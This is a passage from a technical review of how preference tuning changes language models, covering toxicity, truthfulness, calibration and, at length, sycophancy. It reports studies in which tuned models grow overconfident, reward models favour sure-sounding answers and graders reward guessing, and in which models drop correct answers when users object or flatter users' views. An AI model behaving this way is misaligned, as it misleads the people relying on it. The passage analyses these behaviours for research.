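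The toxicity results show more clearly what comparisons can add. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT, which copies the preferred answers, made the models slightly more toxic. PPO and DPO brought toxicity back down. They also learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and this comparison can correct a fault only if the two answers differ in it.

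### What the test formats could hide

The worst result, on stereotypes, and the best, on morality, may both come from a tendency to agree. The prompts for both tests end with "Between Yes and No, I choose", and "yes" is the biased answer to every stereotype and the right answer to every moral question. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get the worst possible score on stereotypes and a perfect score on morality. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data made the models more inclined to agree with users. That would explain both results. The moral test could not reveal this inclination because it included no harmless actions, for which the right answer would be "no".

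On TruthfulQA, the model had to repeat the correct option in full, and an answer that matched none of the options counted as a failure. The base models followed this format 92% to 100% of the time, but Li and colleagues don't give the rate for the tuned models, so some of the fall in scores may reflect a change in how the models replied. In one example from the study, the model wrote the number of the right option followed by the text of a wrong one.

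The models are also small and old. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But that work compared models of different sizes, which is little evidence of how tuning changes a large one. RLHF doubled the TruthfulQA score of the InstructGPT models, some of which are much larger. Together, these results suggest that the effect on truthfulness depends on the data, the model and the test format, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

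### When preference training reduces factual errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. They first trained it on 1,000 example answers. They then had workers compare its answers on about 2,800 other questions and used those comparisons for ordinary RLHF.

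In a second version, the same workers marked individual errors instead of choosing between answers. Three reward models were trained on these marks. One scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, another scored the factual support for each sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer. The table shows the scores these models gave to answers to 948 test questions.

| Training | Sentences without a factual error | Parts judged relevant | Completeness score |
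|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| SFT on all 3,853 examples | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| SFT on 1,000, then ordinary RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| SFT on 1,000, then fine-grained RLHF | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

Ordinary RLHF reduced factual errors but made the answers less relevant. Training on nearly four times as many example answers (second row) improved factual support by less than a point, while training on comparisons improved it by about 3 points, so RLHF's gain did not come simply from using more questions. The fine-grained model has an unfair advantage in this table because, unlike the ordinary RLHF model, it was trained against the same reward models that supply the scores. People who checked answers to 200 of the test questions also found fewer factual errors and more irrelevance after ordinary RLHF, but they came from the group that had supplied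 the feedback.

In the fine-grained version, the choice of reward directly affected accuracy. When Wu and colleagues left out the factual reward, the share of supported sentences on their development questions fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, well below the SFT model's 73.5%, while the share of relevant parts rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. The model had learned to answer the question directly without using the passages, and it made up much of what it wrote. Putting less weight on relevance produced longer answers with more factual support.

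The study counts a claim as a factual error if the passages do not support it, so it measures faithfulness to a source, which TruthfulQA does not. RLHF made InstructGPT worse than its SFT version on a similar kind of faithfulness, so training on comparisons does not generally produce the gain seen in T5.

### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Accuracy doesn't tell a user which answers to check. For that, the model's confidence has to carry information, and the expected calibration error captures only part of it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two other common measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

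$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It is 60% confident on ten of them and gets six right, and 90% confident on the other ten and gets nine right. After tuning, the model gives the same answers but reports 80% and 100%, so the calibration error rises from 0 to

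$$\tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.8| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.9 - 1.0| = 0.15$$

| Reported confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| 80% and 100% | 0.15 | 0.190 | 0.70 |
| 75% on every question | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

Tuning has made the model overconfident, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so a user could still check the less confident half first. A model that was right 75% of the time and reported 75% confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error depends on how the tester groups the answers, so figures from studies with different groupings aren't strictly comparable.

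### Confidence in base models and their chat versions

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model released in March 2023. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the report documented that post-training with RLHF had damaged the model's calibration. They looked for similar measurements in reports on nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found none. They call this an illustration, not a complete survey, but it explains why the newer evidence comes mostly from outside researchers testing open models.

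In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, they also tested each chat model with the plain prompt used for its base model.

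| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Calibration error, base | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
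| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every chat model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. With the prompt held fixed, post-training added an average of 0.131 to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.027. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage or in words did not reverse the pattern.

The direction of the change fits the sharpening of probabilities that the theory predicts. But these are released models, so the comparison can't isolate preference tuning. The increase also varies from 0.05 to 0.36, so knowing only that a model was tuned is little help in predicting how overconfident it will be. In the four small models that Li and colleagues tuned, SFT had already made output more predictable before PPO or DPO narrowed it further. They measured this on text completions, not on questions with right answers,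 so the result shows at which stage some of the sharpening happens but not at which stage calibration gets worse.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference tuning could also change confidence through the wording of answers. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reward models used in PPO often give higher scores to highly confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in their reward model's worst errors, where answers that admitted a lack of information scored too low.

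A developer could prevent some sharpening of probabilities with a stronger KL penalty. But if the reward is higher for confident wording, a stronger penalty only slows the shift towards that wording. Correcting it requires changing the judgements or the reward model.

### More confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message.

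The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points respectively. The pattern also held for mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

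Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret this as a form of self-consistency, in which a model would not have given an answer unless it was confident in it. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, including the three wrong ones. Only one of the four answers can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

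This is unwarranted sensitivity, since the label on the answer adds no evidence. Developers can use the effect to improve calibration. Moving a model's answer into a user message before asking for the model's confidence reduced calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in what the user says. The experiment did not include base models or intermediate checkpoints, so it can't show whether preference tuning creates the bias.

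### The same data with three training objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the objectives more directly. They started from the chat version of Qwen3 4B and trained separate copies with SFT, DPO and GRPO, on material from the same seven benchmarks that supplied the tests. The tasks included reading comprehension, common sense, mathematics and trivia. For open-ended tasks, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability of "yes" served as its confidence. These are the averages over the seven tests:

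| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' averages, GRPO and DPO both reduced calibration error, though much less than SFT did, and only DPO lowered AUROC. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's summary, which states that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Most of the improvement in calibration error under GRPO and DPO came from higher accuracy, as the models' confidence stayed close to 100% on nearly all answers. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, the second-least confident tenth of the DPO model's answers averaged essentially 100% confidence but only 76% accuracy. The corresponding tenth for the SFT model averaged 75.5% confidence and 75.2% accuracy.

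The preference data in this experiment contained no human preferences. The rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option for tasks with fixed options, and an empty string for mathematics and trivia. GRPO rewarded correct answers, which makes it a form of RLVR in the terms used here. The study therefore compares the effects of training with different losses on correctness labels, and can't show how people's preference for confident answers affects a model.

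What the loss does can be worked out from the formula for the optimum. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, option $a$ is right 60% of the time and option $b$ 40%. Each question puts the right option above the wrong one, so $a$ wins 60% of the comparisons. Writing $p_a$ and $p_b$ for these shares, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log(p_a/p_b)$, and DPO's optimum is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

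Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, so the exponent is 20. If the reference model starts out undecided, the odds of $a$ become $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, and the model is 99.97% confident in an option that is right 60% of the time. The optimum is 60% for SFT on the same labels, and also for DPO with $\beta = 1$ and an undecided reference. A low $\beta$ can therefore make the optimal DPO model overconfident even when every label is correct.

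Pairing correct solutions with empty strings as the rejected answers does not train a model to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one. This may be why DPO's AUROC on the mathematics problems fell from 0.773 to 0.629, although Xie and colleagues did not test other kinds of rejected answer.

The starting model was overconfident after reinforcement learning, and SFT corrected this on the same seven benchmarks used for training. The training examples included the model judging its own answers. Whether the correction extends to other subjects is still unknown.

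The main practical benefit was control over how often the model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model look up supporting documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. For the SFT model, the share ranged from under 2% to over 83%. Looking up 58% of the questions gave the SFT model 95% of the accuracy gain it got from looking up all of them.

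### Rewarding accurate confidence

If training usually ignores calibration, developers can add it to the reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They then compared each score with a fact-check of the sentence. Scaling both to lie between 0 and 1, with $c$ for confidence and $f$ for factual correctness, the central part of the GRPO reward is

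$$f \log c + (1 - f)\log(1 - c)$$

The score is highest when the confidence $c$ equals the correctness $f$, where its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. For a sentence with a correctness of 0.6, a confidence of 0.6 gives a score of −0.67, and a confidence of 0.9 gives −0.98.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that had identical sentences and differed only in their confidence scores. The preferred answer had the scores from the fact-check, and the rejected one had different, randomly chosen scores. The comparisons therefore could not reward length, style or content.

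Training used questions about people, places and other entities that users had mentioned to chatbots (WildHallu). Two of the three test sets, Bios and PopQA, were not used in training. The table shows Llama 3 8B's calibration error, in percentage points, when it scored a fixed text, and the correlation between its ranking of the sentences and the fact-checks.

| Training | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA | Rank correlation |
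|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 6.0 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 0.01–0.09 |
| SFT on fact-check scores | 15.2 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 0.51–0.56 |
| The same, then GRPO | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0.57–0.65 |
| The same, then DPO | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 0.60–0.66 |

Like the model that reports 75% for everything, the untrained model had low error on WildHallu because its average confidence was about right, even though its scores barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. SFT corrected how the scores ranked true and false sentences but not the average level of confidence. GRPO and DPO improved both, and the gains carried over to the two unfamiliar test sets. Answer length and factual accuracy stayed about the same when the models wrote their own text.

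SFT did best in the experiment by Xie and colleagues but clearly worse than GRPO and DPO in this one. One likely reason is that the two studies measured confidence differently. SFT pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, and Xie and colleagues measured those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had the model write its most probable score. If six in ten sentences of some type scored 10 and the rest scored 0, a model that had learned those frequencies perfectly would always write 10, while the logarithmic reward would favour writing 6. This would explain GRPO's advantage but not DPO's, because the DPO pairs don't reward writing the average.

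GPT-4o checked the facts for both the DPO training pairs and the final tests, so DPO may have partly fitted the model to GPT-4o's judging habits. GRPO's training rewards came from a copy of the model being trained, so GPT-4o was a held-out judge for GRPO, and the results were about as good. A DPO version trained on the model's own fact-checks did slightly worse than the GPT-4o version but still beat the best earlier method. Preference tuning can therefore improve calibration, at least when the preferences are about calibration and there is evidence to check each claim against.

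### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to how developers score answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize their argument, most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better choice even at $p = 0.01$. Developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

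They propose scoring that makes a confident error cost more than an admission of ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and an abstention earns 0, answering pays only when

$$p - k(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $k = 9$, the threshold is 90%.

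The argument applies to any training signal with the same structure. Xie and colleagues used a GRPO reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and their DPO pairs for mathematics and trivia always ranked an answer above an empty reply. Human comparisons have no fixed scoring rule, so their effect depends on the judges, who may prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer if they can check it but may otherwise prefer the confident guess.

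A penalty for errors would not be enough without some calibration. A model that is 99% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time would answer everything at $k = 9$ if it acted on its stated confidence, and would lose 3 points per question on average. Over many rounds of training, the penalty could correct this on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar ones, the model's decision to abstain would depend on how well its confidence generalizes. The tests on Bios and PopQA cover only factual writing about named entities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that hedges every reply gives users no useful signal either, so a test of abstention also has to count the questions that the model declined but could have answered correctly.

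## Sycophancy measured at each training stage

An overconfident model can still drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects to it. Early studies disagreed about where this behaviour comes from. As Yao and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five chat assistants and looked for its source in Anthropic's preference data, where matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

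These findings are compatible. Comparisons that reward agreement push a model towards it, as the theory of amplification predicts, but the model may have been agreeable before it was trained on them. Other early results for base models conflicted more directly. According to Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters, while the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost none.

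### Tests of rebuttals, opinions and social flattery

Yang and colleagues tracked sycophancy across the training stages of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion) by running three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SmolLM3's preference stage used anchored preference optimization (APO), a relative of DPO.

SycEval, the rebuttal test described earlier, uses objections of four strengths to answers on mathematics and medicine. When the model's first answer is right, every objection argues for an invented wrong answer. Each strength is used twice, once in a reply to the model's answer and once before the question in a new prompt, so each question gives eight trials. The score is the share of these trials in which a right answer becomes wrong.

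The second benchmark uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, which cover politics, philosophy and research on language processing. In one item, a researcher called Mark says he values work on interpreting models, then asks whether most such work is on the wrong track. A model that sides with Mark counts as sycophantic. The score excludes answers that take no side, and 50% is neutral.

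ELEPHANT tests social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image. Its prompts include requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT-4o marks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Comfort is sometimes the right response, so a high score is not always a fault. But people who answered the same requests for advice validated the user 19% of the time, while the three released models did so 61 to 89% of the time.

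The table gives the percentage of responses that each benchmark scored as sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
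| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. Every SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model.

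On the opinion test, that percentage overstates how much sycophancy was present before preference tuning, because a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3's base model was 22.1 points above neutral. SFT added 12.7 points and DPO another 7.2, so 83% of the DPO checkpoint's excess over neutral came from pretraining and SFT. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose score rose on every test.

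The largest change at any single stage after SFT came during RLVR, not preference tuning. Olmo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points at its RLVR stage. That stage used scores from a judge model as well as checkable rewards, so the checkable rewards may not have caused the rise. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by only 1.5 points at its RLVR stage.

### What the averages hide

The rebuttal score pools mathematics and medicine. In Tülu 3, SFT cut the rate on mathematics from 54.6% to 27.6% but raised it on medicine from 61.2% to 79.6%. The score counts only trials in which the first answer was right, and the pooled rates imply that medicine's share of these trials fell from about two-thirds to 45%. With the base model's mix of trials, the SFT checkpoint's pooled rate would have been about 62%, slightly above the base model's 59%. The fall in the table is therefore poor evidence that SFT made Tülu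 3 more resistant to rebuttals.

The comparison between SFT and preference tuning is more reliable because the mix of subjects hardly changed between those stages. The medical sycophancy rate fell in all three models, by 2.5 to 9.7 points, although the smallest fall is within the margin of error. The mathematics rate fell in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but rose by 6.6 points in Olmo 3.

The social score averages four of the seven measures that Yang and colleagues collected, and some of DPO's largest effects are in the other three. When Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9% in Olmo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3. It also made Olmo 3 more likely to validate the poster's feelings (74.0% to 87.6%) but less likely to accept the poster's framing (87.7% to 70.5%). Olmo 3 apparently became gentler with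 these posters but questioned their account more often, and these two changes would mostly cancel out in an average.

### Habits inherited through SFT data

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly develops during pretraining and SFT. The benchmark results support this conclusion as far as the preference stages of these three models are concerned. But they don't rule out preference tuning as an earlier cause, because other preference-tuned chat models wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data.

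Suppose RLHF taught one company's chat model to open every reply with reassurance. If another developer uses those replies as SFT examples, the new model will learn the same opening before any preference tuning. A stage-by-stage test would find sycophancy at SFT, even though preference tuning had produced it in the first model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this kind of influence. A direct test would train two copies of a base model on the same requests, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from chat models.

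They also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how far each training text moved the activations along that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT.

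This evidence is weaker than the benchmarks. The highest-scoring data included mathematics problems about a "Mr. Johnson" and a summary of a friendly email, none of which contains flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring texts often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track tone. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because DPO learns from differences between answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families.

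### Gap, push and flip

Most of these tests count changed answers, which depends on both how strongly the user's claim affects the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Tülu 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each answer letter, so no judge model had to interpret a reply.

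Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer to the bare question and $x$ the option that a suggestion $s$ names. With $p_0$ for probabilities without the suggestion and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ for probabilities with it,

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log \frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{gap}(s) = \log \frac{p(\hat a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}, \qquad \mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \mathrm{gap}(s)$$

The first gap is the lead of the model's own answer, which Yao and colleagues call its firmness. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the most probable answer. This requires a push at least as large as the lead, but a push that large does not guarantee a flip, because a third option may be more probable than $x$.

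For example, a model with a lead of 1 assigns its own answer 2.7 times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 1.5 turns that lead into a deficit of 0.5, so the answer can flip. A second model, with a lead of 5, assigns its own answer 148 times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 3 still leaves its answer 7.4 times as likely, so the answer cannot flip. The suggestion moved the second model twice as far, but a test that counts changed answers would rate that model as more resistant.

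Real models differ in this way before and after post-training (all training after pretraining). In the study by Yao and colleagues, post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. In OLMo 2, the lead grew at every stage. In Tülu 3, it grew at SFT and DPO, then stayed level. When the prompt included "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models with larger leads changed fewer correct answers than their base models did, although the sentence pushed them no less toward the suggested answer. Their larger leads would also make them less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

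*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reached a similar result with 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It used the same kind of split under other names and found that instruction tuning acts mainly by increasing the true answer's lead. The effect of tuning on changed answers depended on model size. Small models could become less robust than their base versions, while large ones usually became more robust. The study compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

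Their results also depended heavily on how the test was worded. Across all models, a false claim by an expert flipped 55% of answers, and a majority opinion flipped 21%. A user's own claim flipped 17% when the user sounded very unsure and 47% when they sounded very sure. Social details that did not favor any answer, such as saying that the user was a professor, flipped fewer than 1%.

The push also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of a model's log-probabilities. If training multiplied every difference by four, a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5 would become 4 and 6. Every answer would stay the same, but the push would look four times as strong. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divide each shift by the spread of the model's leads. Yao and colleagues report raw differences, so part of the larger push in some released models may reflect only a change of scale.

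### Claims in the prompt

Base models already respond differently to different speakers. Yao and colleagues varied who made a claim and how forcefully, then ranked the versions by how much each moved the models. A professor's statement moved the base models more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons on four question sets, the same version had the larger effect on a base model and its released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training changed the size of the differences much more than their direction.

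Some of this sensitivity is warranted, since a professor's view is better evidence than an unreliable stranger's. But much of the effect had nothing to do with evidence. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's statement had about the same effect as this sentence, and the professor's effect was only about 1 unit of log-odds larger.

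Post-training changed these values more in some recipes than in others. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it left a professor's or user's claim 2 to 4 units above a bare mention, while models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base model's values. In every lineage, it also slightly reduced the weight given to the unreliable stranger's claim.

The smaller models also gave users too much weight, moving further when a user insisted than when a professor made a statement. Larger base models gave the professor relatively more weight. At 8 billion parameters, the user's plain statement moved the Llama 3.1 base model 0.75 units further than the professor's did, but at 70 billion the difference was only 0.13. Base models have no preference training, so this change must come from pretraining at a larger scale.

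### Objections after the model has answered

The results were different when the objection came in a second message. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by lead and compared models at equal leads, so that differences in firmness would not distort the comparison.

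The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers. They gave up almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in any other group, except the two least firm groups in Qwen2.5. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Each post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base at every level of firmness, so larger leads can't explain the difference. The pattern held on three question sets, but base models also gave up answers on the fourth, where each question had only two options.

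In Tülu 3, sycophancy appeared and peaked at SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at SFT, DPO and the final stage. The increase at SFT is uncertain because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left no baseline for the SFT checkpoint. DPO still clearly had opposite effects in the two recipes.

Naming another answer had a much larger effect. Post-trained models abandoned 12 to 52% of their correct answers when the original prompt included "I think the answer is B", and 61 to 100% when the user said it in reply to the model's answer. In most models, the firmness of an answer made little difference, and OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's view as evidence would keep firm answers more often than weak ones. Qwen2.5's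 chat version did, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

A model that handled disagreement well would keep a firm answer under an empty objection, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and give way less often as its firmness increased. None of the 13 checkpoints did all three, although each behavior appeared in at least one. The study covers only single-letter answers and one round of objection. A model that first explained its reasoning might defend its answer better.

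### Why the studies disagree about base models

The Llama 3.1 base model gave up 59% of its correct answers in the rebuttal test by Yang and colleagues, but no more than 20% in any group when Yao and colleagues wrote, "Are you sure?" The tests differed in how they collected answers and in what the objections contained. Yang and colleagues collected free-form answers after rebuttals that named a wrong answer and often supported it with an invented explanation or citation. Half of these rebuttals came before the question, so they were claims in the prompt, which base models responded to in both studies. Yao and colleagues read letter probabilities after an objection that gave no alternative answer or reason. When their objection did name an alternative, the same base model gave up about half of its answers, which is much closer to 59%.

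The prompt format probably widened the difference. For base models, Yang and colleagues wrote out the question, the first answer and the user's objection as plain text, followed by the label "Revised Answer:". A model that continues text would be likely to write a different answer after that label, even if it had no tendency to please the user. On the social test, only 15 to 48% of the base models' responses were coherent and on topic. For both reasons, the base models' scores are the least reliable in the study.

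Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less sycophancy in base models than in their chat versions (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*). They added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer, wrong examples and a false record of the model's own earlier reply. Across all the tests, Llama 3.1's base model switched from the right answer to the suggested one 11 times, and its chat version did so about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 also switched less than 4% as often as their chat versions.

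This conflicts with the single-prompt results from Yao and colleagues, who found that base models changed more answers than the models trained from them. The two studies share four model families. The flip counts don't show how many questions each base model first answered correctly, and a model that handled the format poorly would have had fewer correct answers to lose. Yao and colleagues began the reply with "Answer:", while Gupta and colleagues read the next token straight after a request for a single letter. It would take a direct test to show whether this difference explains the conflict.

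Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cues in the models' activations. The base models' activations weakly separated the questions on which the chat model later changed its answer from those on which it didn't. The separation was clearest for suggested answers, which raised the AUROC by 0.17 compared with the same questions without a cue. Five other cues raised it by 0.03 on average. This fits the finding that base models already respond to a stated opinion, even if it rarely changes their answers in this format. The tests left out "Are you sure?", so they don't show whether the same is true of objections in conversation.

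Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 flips in the base model and about 3,680 in the chat version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Training on that data may have given even the base model some of the behavior that preference tuning produces, though the study can't test this explanation.

### How preference data can add or remove sycophancy

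Olmo 3 is the clearest case of sycophancy increasing at the preference stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues took 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways. Olmo 3 gave up 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

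Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points between the same two checkpoints, but Olmo 3 already gave way 60.5% of the time at SFT. Their 11 rebuttals were harsher. None named an alternative answer, and most gave little or no support for the objection. Harsh rebuttals may make both checkpoints give way so often that they hide a difference milder ones would reveal.

About half of Olmo 3's preference data came from pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula shows what such pairs teach. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to an answer. Given two answers $y$ and $y'$, one from each model, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one is

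$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right)$$

The reward that best fits the data is therefore $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. It favours anything the strong model writes more often than the weak one, including the strong model's faults. Qwen3 32B backed down when challenged 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so Blank and colleagues expected this difference to carry over to the tuned model.

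Researchers trained 15 copies of Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, each with a different pair of models as the sources. The log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. With the original Qwen3 pairs, the trained model was sycophantic 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the SFT checkpoint. When the labels were reversed so that the weak model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from which answers were labeled as preferred.

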